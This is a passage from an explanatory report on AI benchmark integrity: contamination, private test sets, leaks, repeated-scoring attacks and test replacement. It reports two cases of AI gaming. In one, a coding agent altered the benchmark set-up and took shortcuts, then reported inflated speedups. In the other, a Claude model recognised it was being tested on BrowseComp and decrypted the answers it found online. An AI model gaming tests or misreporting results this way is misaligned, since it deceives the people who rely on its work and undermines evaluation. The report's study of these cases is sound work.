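| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

SWE-2 lost almost three times as many points as Claude Opus 5.5. Its developers may have tuned it too closely to the older edition, or it may be worse at large tasks. We can't tell which from these figures, because the new edition is not a near-copy of the older one.

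### An agent tuned to one suite

In *The benchmarkpocalypse* (Luu, 2026), the software engineer Dan Luu describes testing a program written by an AI agent. Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol spend a month building a regular-expression engine, which searches text for patterns. The agent's target was rebar, a fairly comprehensive suite of speed tests for such engines. Luu told the agent not to overfit to the suite but barely supervised it.

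The agent reported that its engine had become 1.4 times as fast on rebar as the established engine for the programming language Rust. Luu then tried the agent's engine on benchmarks the agent hadn't been working on, those for the text-search tool ripgrep. It took ten times as long as the Rust engine, and some searches ran so long that Luu gave up on them.

Luu next told the agent that its work would be judged on a hidden test. After more work, the engine took 2.4 times as long as the Rust engine on the ripgrep tests overall, and four times as long on those that Luu thought mattered. Knowing about the hidden test seems to have helped more than the earlier instruction not to overfit. But Luu didn't have a second agent keep working without being told about the test, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the message and how much from the extra work. Luu had seen the same trick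 work before but hadn't tried enough cases to know how general it was.

Before publishing, Luu discovered that the original claim was wrong. The agent had changed how the rebar tests ran, in a way that allowed extra optimizations. Under the proper conditions, its engine took 1.5 times as long as the Rust engine, rather than being 1.4 times as fast. The correction reduced the gap between the suites from a factor of about 3.4 (1.4 × 2.4) to 1.6 (2.4 ÷ 1.5), measured by how much worse the engine's speed relative to Rust's was on the ripgrep tests than on rebar.

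A few hours later the agent claimed to be ahead again by a factor of 1.28. Luu found more shortcuts within a minute. In one test, the engine had to count the matches for a pattern that always matches the whole text exactly once, and it returned the count without reading the text. Like a compiler that skipped Dhrystone's work, it got the right answer but made the timing meaningless. After Luu fixed this and similar problems, the engine took 1.4 times as long as Rust's. After another night's work it was supposedly 1.5 times as fast, though Luu did not vouch for that figure.

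Luu wrote the post quickly and warned that its numbers were more likely than usual to be wrong. The Rust engine ran both suites and serves as a comparison, so longer searches alone can't explain why the second suite looked worse. But ripgrep is built on the Rust engine, whose developers have probably tuned it for that kind of search, so some of the gap may reflect the Rust engine's strengths rather than the agent's overfitting.

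*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar check into coding tasks. The agent can see tests that try each feature separately, while hidden tests combine the same features as a real user might. The two sets are closer to each other than rebar and ripgrep are, because both test the same program against the same description.

### What a gap can prove

If a model scores lower on a new test whose items are no harder, and the gap is too large to be chance, then some of its success on the old test doesn't transfer to the new one. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a drop from GSM8K to GSM1k could come from memorized answers, habits fitted to GSM8K's style, or differences between the tests that the matching missed, and that scores alone can't show which.

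Proof of a leak has to come from other kinds of evidence. Qin and colleagues gave test questions to four base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to act as assistants, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same tests, with the correct answers. It reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K's test problems and 96.3% of those in HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced only 0.8% and 9.1%.

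That is strong evidence that ERNIE's training data included the tests, but it doesn't show how many points the model gained. Qin and colleagues marked every reproduced item as wrong, which cut ERNIE's average across 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first to last of the four. This drop probably overstates the gain, since ERNIE could presumably have solved some of those items without seeing them first.

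A gap also doesn't prove that anyone meant to cheat. Luu's agent overfitted despite instructions not to, and a compiler engineer may build a sound method that happens to help few programs besides the benchmark. The intent may not matter much to a buyer, because the old score is a poor guide to other work either way.

A model that shows no gap may still have seen the test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that did equally well on GSM8K and GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues doubted that the company had protected only its largest model from leaked problems, and thought it more likely that the model was good enough to solve new ones anyway. A gap can also be misleadingly small if the near-copy is too close to the original. If leaked answers still help after the changes, as they did in Singh's experiment, they raise both scores, and the gap shows only part of the false gain.

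## Keeping test items private

Near-copies of a test can expose narrow tuning only after a developer has earned a misleading score. Many AI testers try to prevent some of this tuning by withholding their test items. SPEC has never done so. Everyone who licenses its 2026 suites gets the programs' source code and input data, including the compiler companies whose products affect the scores. The licence limits copying, but it doesn't keep the programs secret, because any compiler developer can get one. SPEC explains that a user who finds a compiler bug generally can't send a whole benchmark to the compiler's developer unless the developer also has a licence, with an exception for programs under the GPL, a common open-source licence.

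SPEC can be open about its test programs because a machine still has to run them, while an AI model that has learned an answer can repeat it. SPEC's record is therefore not evidence for or against keeping AI test items private.

### Who sees the items

ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI tests, has one of the most detailed arrangements for keeping test items private. In the first two editions of ARC-AGI, a model sees examples of how one coloured grid turns into another, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The third edition uses small games without instructions. ARC Prize publishes some tasks for practice and holds back two other sets, which in ARC-AGI-2 have 120 tasks each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

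ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models over the internet, so the tasks pass through the developers' servers. Only a few trusted people have access to the private set, which decides the winners of an annual competition. Competitors submit programs that run without internet access, so the tasks never reach the competitors' own machines. During the 2025 competition, the public standings showed scores on the semi-private set, so competitors could tune their programs to the standings without learning anything directly about the private tasks that decided the prizes.

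SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI's successor to SWE-bench, has 731 public problems, 276 commercial ones and 858 held-out ones (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). The commercial problems come from startups' private code. Scale AI can't release them for legal reasons, but it publishes models' scores on them. The held-out problems resemble the public ones but come from different projects, and Scale AI is keeping them to check for overfitting in the future.

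The two private sets protect against different things. A startup's code has probably never been on the open web, so a model is unlikely to have learned the fixes in training. The held-out problems don't come from startups, so their fixes are presumably in public repositories, like those of the public problems. Keeping these problems private hides which fixes Scale AI chose, but a model may still have seen the fixes in training.

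*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) distinguishes controlling access to a test from writing original tasks whose solutions were never public, and describes a coding test that does both. Experts wrote 100 tasks for codebases they knew, and the test's makers keep 76 private. The makers also compared the tasks with 93 public benchmark datasets to look for close matches.

MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, hides half the prompts in AILuminate, which tests whether chatbots give harmful answers. The first version, released in December 2024, had about 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones for official tests. MLCommons sends the hidden prompts to each system, and other AI models judge the answers. A developer who knew the hidden prompts could train a chatbot to refuse those requests but still answer similar ones, even though the prompts have no set answers to memorize.

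### FrontierMath and its sponsor

FrontierMath's problems are private too, but they belong to OpenAI, one of the companies whose models are tested on them. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the test and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems.

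Epoch AI had also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was paying for FrontierMath. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but didn't get permission until OpenAI was about to announce its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about the arrangement. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with them.

In a statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI mentions a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train models on the problems. One reader urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing. Even with a written promise not to train on the problems, a developer that had them could use them to choose between versions of a model, or commission training problems on the same topics.

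To allow an independent check, Epoch AI prepared a holdout of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician. He believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout.

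The holdout is better than a promise, but it has two weaknesses. OpenAI could in principle pay mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, since it has the statements. The set is also small. Suppose a model solves about 25% of the problems and has no unfair advantage on the other 250. The gap between its scores on the two sets would still have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{250} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{50}} \approx 0.067$$

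or 6.7 percentage points. Only a gap of more than about 13 points would be clear evidence of a problem.

The arrangements compare as follows.

| Set | Who wrote or collected the items | Who runs the test | What developers of the tested systems get |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, semi-private | ARC Prize | ARC Prize | The tasks, during the test |
| ARC-AGI, private | ARC Prize | ARC Prize, offline | Scores only |
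| SWE-bench Pro, commercial | Scale AI, from startups' code | Scale AI | The problems, during the test |
| SWE-bench Pro, held-out | Scale AI, from other projects | Scale AI, if it suspects overfitting | Nothing until then |
| AILuminate, hidden | Writers working for MLCommons | MLCommons | The prompts, during the test |
| FrontierMath, original problems | Mathematicians working with Epoch AI | Epoch AI and OpenAI | OpenAI has the problems and solutions; others get the problems during the test |
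| FrontierMath, holdout | Mathematicians working with Epoch AI | Epoch AI | OpenAI has the problems; others get them during the test |

OpenAI also commissioned harder problems, which became Tier 4. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of that tier. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that in September 2026, about 14 months after the tier's launch, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

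Epoch AI had meanwhile changed the test, correcting 12 Tier 4 problems and removing seven in June 2026, which left 43. If all 19 changed problems had been impossible to pass, GPT-5 Pro's six successes would have been about 20% of the sound problems instead of 13% of the total. Correcting errors therefore explains only a small part of the rise to OpenAI's reported 98%.

Most of the progress on Tier 4 is probably real, even though OpenAI paid for the test that its model saturated. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, reported in October that GPT-6 Astra also correctly answered seven of ten problems that OpenAI had never owned and that the project had kept private until after the test. Neither result rules out some help from OpenAI's access to the Tier 4 problems.

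Competitors also made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-2's private set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% and that the top score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. The winning programs are open source and run offline. A test can become too easy even when keeping it private prevents its answers from leaking.

### How private items leak

Testing a commercial model usually means sending it the items. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to retain any data from its semi-private set, but acknowledges that some of the data may still leak over time. Outsiders can't inspect the developers' servers, so the arrangement depends partly on trust.

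ARC Prize also checks scores for signs that its semi-private tasks have leaked. Developers can train on the public tasks, so models should score higher on them. If the gap between public and semi-private scores narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. But the gap must also narrow as scores approach 100%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so its score on the public tasks could be at most 2.5 points higher.

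Chance differences are also a problem for this kind of check. ARC Prize verifies an outside submission on ARC-AGI-2 only if its public and semi-private scores agree within three points. Suppose a system has a true pass rate of 50% on both kinds of task. Its score on 120 semi-private tasks would differ from 50% by more than three points about half the time by chance, so a failed check is weak evidence of overfitting.

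A tester who keeps its questions private may have to leave out an important model. Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let the company keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests under that condition and said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. The refusal protected the test but left buyers without a score they wanted.

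Developers can also prepare for private items without seeing them. People who write test items may write training tasks for AI companies too, and could reuse an idea without copying any text. Scale AI, for example, builds tests and also sells training data to AI developers. This is a conflict of interest, though not evidence of a leak. A tester can reduce the risk by forbidding its writers to produce similar tasks for developers, but such a ban would be hard to enforce and wouldn't cover people who learn the style from the public examples.

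Claude Opus 5's record score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, set in July 2026, led to a dispute about this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes tests on Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and statistically tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

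Ning thought this pattern fitted training on similar games, but acknowledged that Witness couldn't identify what data Anthropic had used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results didn't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning, and two puzzles are too few to settle the matter. Even if Ning is right, ARC Prize's private set worked as intended, because a developer can train a model on a genre of puzzle without any private items leaking. A tester who wants to measure how models handle unfamiliar problems needs new kinds of items, which secrecy alone can't provide.

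An AI agent with internet access can find a test's answers online while taking it. BrowseComp, a test from OpenAI, asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. OpenAI published its questions and answers in encrypted form, along with the means to decrypt them. In 2026 Anthropic reported that a Claude model working on BrowseComp suspected that a question was part of a test, identified the test, found the encrypted answers online, and decrypted them. Anthropic found few such cases, and they barely affected the model's overall score.

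Encryption of this kind can keep readable answers out of training data that developers collect automatically, but it can't stop an agent that looks for the key. An agent can also reveal private questions to other companies through its searches, which is one reason ARC Prize turns off web search. BrowseComp has to allow web search because it is meant to measure how well a model searches.

### What repeated scoring gives away

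A private test leaks a little information every time its owner reports a score. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each with a true pass rate of 70%, and tests them all on the same 500 private items. The standard error of each score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.0205$$

or about two points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true rate. The developer can expect to report about 73.2%, which is roughly three points too high, although no version is better than the others and nobody has seen an item.

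Versions of the same model usually fail many of the same items, which reduces the effect. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores' chance errors, the expected inflation becomes

$$1.54 \times \mathrm{SE} \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.75, the inflation falls by half, to about 1.6 points. A larger test also reduces the inflation, but halving it takes four times as many items.

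The inflation grows slowly with the number of versions if the developer just picks the best one. With 100 independent versions, it would be about five points. A developer who uses each score to design the next entry can inflate the score much more.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) described an attack that needs no knowledge of the questions. On a test of 500 yes-or-no items, an attacker submits 100 sets of random answers and keeps those that score above 50%, about half of them. Each of these sets is, by luck, slightly better than chance on this test. The attacker then combines them by taking the majority answer to each item, which should give a score of about 60%. With 1,000 random sets, the combined entry should score about 79%, yet it would still get only half of any new items right.

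Their defence, the Ladder, withholds small changes in the score. Let $a_t$ be the accuracy of entry $t$ and $A_{t-1}$ the score currently on display. The tester chooses a margin $\eta$ and follows this rule:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t \text{ rounded to the nearest multiple of } \eta & \text{if } a_t > A_{t-1} + \eta \\ A_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the margin is two points and the display shows 70%. An entry that scores 71.4% doesn't change the display, so the developer learns only that it didn't beat the old score by enough. An entry that scores 72.6% changes the display to 72%. The scores of the attacker's random sets differ mostly by a point or two, so the Ladder would hide most of the differences that the attack relies on.

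The defence works because the display can change only a limited number of times. With a two-point margin, it can rise at most about 50 times between 0 and 100%, however many entries the developer submits. That limits how much information about the items can get out. Blum and Hardt proved that, after $t$ entries on $n$ items, the chance that the display differs by more than $\varepsilon + \eta$ from the best true accuracy so far is at most

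$$\exp\left(-2\varepsilon^2 n + \left(\frac{1}{\eta} + 2\right)\ln\frac{4t}{\eta} + 1\right)$$

If the tester sets the margin well, the error after $k$ entries is at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. Because $k$ appears only inside the logarithm, even a large increase in the number of entries raises this bound only slightly. If the tester reports full scores, the error can grow with $\sqrt{k/n}$.

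For most AI tests, though, the Ladder's guarantee is too loose to be useful. With 100 entries, 100,000 items and a two-point margin, the displayed score is guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to be within about seven points of the true score. With 500 items, even the best choice of margin allows an error of about 42 points. These are worst-case limits, and the Ladder may be much more accurate with ordinary developers. Readers would also lose little if a 500-item test hid changes of less than two points, because such changes could easily be due to chance.

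In practice, letting people check their scores repeatedly doesn't seem to do much damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than 100 contests on the platform Kaggle, where entrants could repeatedly check their scores on one hidden set but were ranked at the end on another. Entrants who overfitted to the first set should have scored lower on the second, but the researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting in most contests. One of them was Hardt, who also helped to show how bad repeated scoring can be.

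The findings are compatible. Kaggle limits how often each team can submit, and entrants have no reason to game the first test set when they know a second will decide the prizes. Many Kaggle test sets are also much larger than those for AI agents. The Kaggle results therefore support repeated scoring when attempts are limited and the final set is fresh. They are weaker evidence that repeated scoring is safe on a 500-item test whose only score is the one a company advertises.

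### Choosing which result to publish

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, accused large AI companies of exploiting this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site ask a question, see answers from two models, and vote for the one they prefer. The site ranks the models by these votes. The paper reports that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models there before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions took a 500-item test like the one above, the best score would be about four points too high on average.

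Reiter summarizes the paper's other complaints in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*. Large companies get much more of Chatbot Arena's data, which they can use to train their models to do well on the site, and the site drops open-source models more often than those from OpenAI and Google. The version of a model that a company submits may also differ from the one it sells. Reiter had considered Chatbot Arena one of the best public rankings and found the results discouraging.

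Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that any developer may test several versions before a release, and that it isn't unfair if some choose to test more than others. It also objected to the paper's claim that training on Arena data could double a model's performance. That figure came from Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by an AI judge, not from people's votes on the site.

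The objection about Arena-Hard is fair, and Reiter's summary repeats the mistake by saying that such training can double Arena scores. But the first reply overlooks a statistical bias in the votes. Choosing the version that people like best is a sensible way to develop a product, whether or not rivals do the same, yet the votes used to choose it will overstate how much people like it. Arena can correct this by basing the published rating only on votes cast after the choice, just as Kaggle uses a second hidden set. But new votes wouldn't remove an advantage gained by training on other visitors' questions, because future visitors will probably ask similar ones.

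### The case for public items

Keeping test items private makes it harder to cheat, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. FrontierMath is an example. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it put the share with errors at 42%. In all, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. By then the test had been in use for about a year and a half, and companies had been quoting scores from it.

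Publishing the problems might have exposed these errors sooner, since any mathematician could have checked them, but it wouldn't have guaranteed that. Faulty items survived in SWE-bench Verified for well over a year although everyone could read them, and few people want to spend several hours or days checking a FrontierMath problem without pay. Still, outsiders can audit a public test if they have a reason to. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public set was broken, and outsiders can't find out whether its private sets have as many faults.

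Public items also let other people repeat a test, as SPEC expects them to. Reiter gives the example of Alejandro Cuadron, who ran OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. Reiter calls OpenAI's choice of set-up gaming, but concedes that it might be justified. Either way, Cuadron could discover the difference only because he had the test. If the items had been private, buyers would have had to accept OpenAI's figure or wait for the owner to rerun the test.

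Buyers also need to read the items to judge whether a test resembles their own work. A hospital considering an AI model learns little from a high score on private "office tasks" if it can't tell whether any of them involve medical records. A vague description of the tasks isn't enough, because small details, such as how much background a model receives, can affect how well it does.

Private tests also give more power to whoever holds the items. ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies, though it says sponsors get no access to its private tasks and no say over its results. An academic panel reviews its policy but not each score. The policy limits each semi-private run to $10,000, yet ARC Prize reports spending about $26,000 on GPT-6 Astra's best run with its standard software. The overspending doesn't make the score wrong. Readers could notice it because ARC Prize publishes its policy and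 costs, but they have no comparable way to check the private tasks.

These arguments are strongest when knowing the items doesn't help a system pass. SPEC's programs meet that condition fairly well, and so do unsolved mathematics problems whose proofs a computer can check. Adamczewski and Bloom chose the 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* from 652 listed as open on a public website. Because all 68 are public, any mathematician can check whether the formal version of a problem matches the original.

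Publishing a test's answer key makes it easy for outsiders to check whether an item is sound, but may soon make it impossible to tell whether a new model solved the item or remembered it. Tests with known answers are therefore worth keeping private, as long as the owner pays other people to find the mistakes that the public can't. Epoch AI's review suggests that AI models can now do part of that work, though sending them the items creates another chance for a leak.

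### Partial openness

Testers can give outsiders some of the benefits of a public test without releasing all the items at once. The simplest way is to publish samples. Our World in Data notes that 12 FrontierMath problems are public, mainly so that researchers can see how the test works.

Even 12 problems can reveal a very high error rate if the tester picks them at random. If 42% of a large set is faulty, the chance that 12 random problems include no faulty ones is $0.58^{12}$, or about 0.1%. But if five of the 12 were faulty, the true rate could plausibly be between 15% and 72%, so the sample would show that the test needed work but not how much. If the tester instead picks the cleanest or most attractive problems, readers can see the format but get no reliable evidence about the rest. Samples must also match the private items in difficulty for developers to practise on them, and ARC Prize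 says its public and semi-private tasks match closely only in ARC-AGI-2.

First Proof instead delays publishing its problems until the answers have been graded. It tested five AI systems on its third batch of ten problems between 2 and 5 October 2026, giving each system 24 hours. Thirty experts graded the anonymized answers on 8 and 9 October. On 14 October the project published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the costs and the logs. Developers had almost no time to prepare for the problems, and outsiders could check all of this less than two weeks after the test began.

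Delayed publication gives outsiders nearly everything that a public test does, except the chance to find errors before the scores appear. It is expensive because published problems can't be reused as a private test. It also tends to produce small tests, which give imprecise scores. GPT-6 Astra's seven correct answers out of ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 35% to 93% on similar problems. Delayed publication suits tests with a steady supply of new items, such as unpublished results from mathematicians' own research. It is less practical for a test like the RLI, where one project may represent days of paid work.

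Another compromise is to let outside evaluators work inside the company that built the model. They could run private items on the company's machines under agreed controls, so the items never enter its ordinary logs. They could also search the training data for those items, which they can't do from outside. This would address the main weakness of zero-retention agreements, which is that no independent party can check whether the company keeps its promise.

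An evaluator embedded in the company would still depend on it for access and might hesitate to publish a damaging result. Their contract would therefore have to specify what the evaluator can inspect and whether the company can block or edit the report. Readers would also have to trust one more organisation, because they couldn't repeat the evaluator's search of the training data. An embedded evaluator is most useful for checking whether test items have leaked and under what conditions the test was run. A panel of experts with no ties to the company could judge the quality of the items by reading them under a confidentiality agreement, without access to the model.

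## Replacing tests and comparing scores across versions

Keeping a test private slows leaks, but models can still become too capable for it to measure. GPT-6 Astra has saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier, and ARC Prize is on its third edition of ARC-AGI. SPEC has replaced its processor suites six times, mainly because machines became too fast for the suites and compiler teams became too familiar with the programs in them. A new edition makes a test informative again, but its scores don't mean the same as scores on the old edition, so they can't continue the same record.

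### SPEC's seven editions

SPEC has released these processor suites since 1989:

| Edition | Release | Years since the previous edition |
|---|---|---|
| CPU 89 | October 1989 | – |
| CPU 92 | January 1992 | 2.3 |
| CPU 95 | August 1995 | 3.6 |
| CPU 2000 | December 1999 | 4.3 |
| CPU 2006 | August 2006 | 6.7 |
| CPU 2017 | June 2017 | 10.8 |
| CPU 2026 | May 2026 | 8.9 |

SPEC's president, Dixit, said in the announcement of the 1995 edition that technology changed so quickly that SPEC had to provide new suites every two to three years (SPEC, 1995). Several programs in the 1992 edition took less than a minute on the fastest machines, so small fluctuations in timing noticeably affected results. Real applications had also grown larger, and compiler writers had learned to optimize individual programs such as eqntott. Jeff Reilly, who managed the release, thought new suites were the best way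 to avoid this kind of optimization. SPEC kept a few programs, including gcc, but changed their workloads or code and gave them new identifying numbers to show that results weren't comparable across editions.

*SPEC CPU Benchmarks* (Gray, 1996) put the useful life of the 1992 edition at three years. Gray, who chaired SPEC's planning committee, was already asking for programs for a "CPU98", but the next edition didn't appear until the end of 1999, and the gaps after that were longer.

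Slower change in hardware explains only part of this. ServeTheHome notes that processor design changed little between 2017 and 2026 compared with the previous decade, when makers turned from faster cores to more cores. But SPEC took even longer to replace its suite in that decade. The 2017 edition's wide use may have been another reason. By April 2026 SPEC had published more than 51,000 results for it, and buyers who switch to a new suite lose most of those comparisons.

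Because SPEC kept the suite for so long, vendors could publish scores inflated by Intel's xalancbmk optimization in 2023, when the suite was almost six years old. On Dixit's schedule, SPEC would have replaced it by 2020, although compiler teams might have found a similar target in the new suite.

### The handover in 2026

SPEC announced the new edition on 5 May 2026. Three months later, anyone submitting a 2017 result to its website had to submit a 2026 result with it. In early November, SPEC stopped accepting 2017 results. Vendors can still publish them elsewhere if they plainly disclose that SPEC has retired the 2017 suite.

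There is no formula for converting scores between the two editions. The new scores are usually lower, partly because the new reference machine is faster. That would be easy to correct for, since it lowers every machine's score by the same factor. The changes to the programs, their data and the rules are harder to correct for, because they affect some machines more than others.

Scores dropped by different amounts on different machines between the 1989 floating-point suite and SPECfp92, so a formula for converting old scores to new ones could be far off. One based on Sun's SPARCstation 2 would have overestimated the SPECfp92 score of IBM's POWERstation 560 by 38%.

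Buyers can instead look at machines tested on both versions. SPEC published graphs of results from such machines, with the names and scores hidden, and described the correlation as "far from perfect". For *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite*, ServeTheHome ran both editions on the same systems to see how their relative positions changed. Vendors had to submit both results during the three-month overlap, which should have added more pairs.

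### New questions every month

AI testers replace items much more often. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with 18 tasks in six categories, including competition mathematics, coding and correcting typing errors in summaries of new scientific papers. Every question has a definite answer that a program can check. The team replaces about a sixth of the questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so the whole test changes in about six months. It keeps new questions private for a month before publishing them.

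The first two updates hardly changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation above 0.997 each time. Average scores fell by about 1.2% in total. These figures are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because most of the test stayed the same. The first update added 90 questions to the original 910, and the second replaced 132 of the resulting 1,000. The drop in scores doesn't measure contamination, because the team was deliberately making the test harder.

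White and colleagues aimed for the best models to score between 30% and 70% on LiveBench. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview led with 64.7%. AIgazine's *Claude 4.5 Opus Tops LiveBench Rankings* reports on a later revision, meant to stop developers from tuning models to the public questions. The leader scored 76.2%, and the top three were within a point of each other. Replacing questions often had kept LiveBench from saturating completely, but the best models already scored above the intended range.

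### Items newer than the model

Testers can also date every item and test each model only on items that appeared after its training data ended. LiveCodeBench, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes problems from the programming-contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces (systems-analysis.ru, *LiveCodeBench*). A model's program must pass every hidden test.

DeepSeek-Coder did worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, and GPT-4o did worse on problems from after its reported cutoff in late 2023. Drops near each model's own cutoff are better evidence of contamination than a drop in one model's scores, because if LeetCode's problems had just become harder, both models should have done worse at the same time. Both models' scores on AtCoder problems were much steadier, so any contamination seems to have depended on the site.

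This method needs a constant supply of new problems. In July 2026, the latest public release of LiveCodeBench contained 1,055 problems, none published after April 2025, so it had no problems that were sure to be new to a model trained on later data. For a model whose data ended in January 2025, it had about 175 such problems, few enough that a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

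The cutoff dates may also be wrong. PELCRA's *LLMLagBench*, which estimates cutoffs by asking models about past events, found that the dates developers give often differ from its estimates by months or years. Testers can allow for this by using only items published after the model's release, but they then have even fewer items and can't test a model on its release day.

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) automated the SWE-bench procedure in *SWE-rebench* to keep producing new software repair tasks. They filtered about 450,000 pull requests down to about 153,400. A language model then wrote installation instructions for the projects so that a program could run their tests. This produced 21,336 usable tasks, from which they chose 294 for the first version of the test. They run every model themselves, with the same prompts and simple agent software.

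AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* compares models' scores on tasks from January and February 2026 with their scores on SWE-bench Verified. The top six models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, but their scores spanned almost six points on the new tasks. AI Productivity presents this as a sign that some of the older scores were contaminated. That may be true, but all six models scored around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, and its faulty items left little room for higher scores. This limit would have narrowed the gaps between the models even if no answers had leaked.

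The monthly sets were also small. The news site AI-Radar reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of one set of 48 tasks. Six percentage points on a set that size is about three tasks. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, the team has since moved to larger, less frequent batches, starting with 110 tasks from March to May 2026. Larger batches give more precise scores, but the first tasks in a batch may be more than two months old when the results appear. Harbor, which distributes the test, lists 860 tasks in all.

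### Items from templates

A program can generate some kinds of item in almost unlimited numbers. LiveBench uses one to create zebra puzzles, in which a model has to work out who is who from a list of clues. In one puzzle, three people stand in a row, each with a different favourite food, nationality and hobby:

- The person who likes garlic is on the far left.
- The Thai person is somewhere to the right of the one who does magic tricks.
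- The Chinese person is between the one who likes cucumber and the one who likes puzzles.

The Thai person's hobby is filmmaking. The Chinese person must be in the middle. Garlic is on the left, so cucumber must be on the right and puzzles on the left. The person who does magic tricks has someone to their right, so they must be in the middle. That puts the Thai person on the right with the remaining hobby.

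There are 216 ways to arrange three people with three attributes, and more than 207 million ways to arrange five people with four. A model therefore can't memorize the answers to all the larger puzzles, but the method of solving them stays the same.

The best measurements of how models' scores change when test questions are replaced come from mathematics problems with new numbers. White and colleagues didn't compare models' scores on old and new puzzles, but they cite a 2024 study by Srivastava and colleagues, who changed the numbers in a well-known set of problems and found that some models, including leading ones, did worse. The VeRA researchers found the same in 2026 with competition problems.

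A generator can always produce new items, but they can become too easy, as new versions of GSM8K problems now are. Makers of template tests can then use harder templates. LiveBench did this by adding more steps and misleading details to a puzzle about who is lying.

### What new items miss

Replacing a test's questions guards against memorized answers but not against training on the same type of question. A developer could train a model on a million zebra puzzles and raise its score on next month's puzzles, especially as LiveBench's code is public. In *Beyond the leaderboard*, Brodsky quotes Gabe Goodhart of IBM on models that have "simply memorized the shape of the problem". IBM's solution is LiveXiv, a test with new charts and tables from scientific papers every month. But a developer could also prepare a model for LiveXiv by giving it plenty of practice at reading charts. That practice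 might well be useful, whereas few people need a model that solves zebra puzzles.

Like near-copies, new items may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a lower score in June than in May doesn't necessarily mean a worse model. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* notes that each release has a fixed set of tasks, so models can be compared fairly within a release.

Testers who need new items every month have little time to check them. Human reviewers had rejected most SWE-bench items for unfair tests or unclear descriptions. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model to spot these faults, using the human ratings from SWE-bench Verified. On 413 examples it hadn't seen, the model was right about unfair tests 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. For unclear descriptions it was right 79% of the time, slightly below the 80% for always giving the more common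 answer. The model's ratings come with each task as a guide, but they are a poor substitute for a human check.

A monthly test can't get the weeks of testing that SPEC's members gave each candidate program. LiveCodeBench's maintainers publish a list of problems with known faults, which at least lets others exclude those problems.

### Putting two sets on one scale

Testers can correct for a change in difficulty by linking, a statistical method for putting scores from different sets of items on one scale. The simplest version uses the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the probability $P$ that a test-taker passes an item:

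$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

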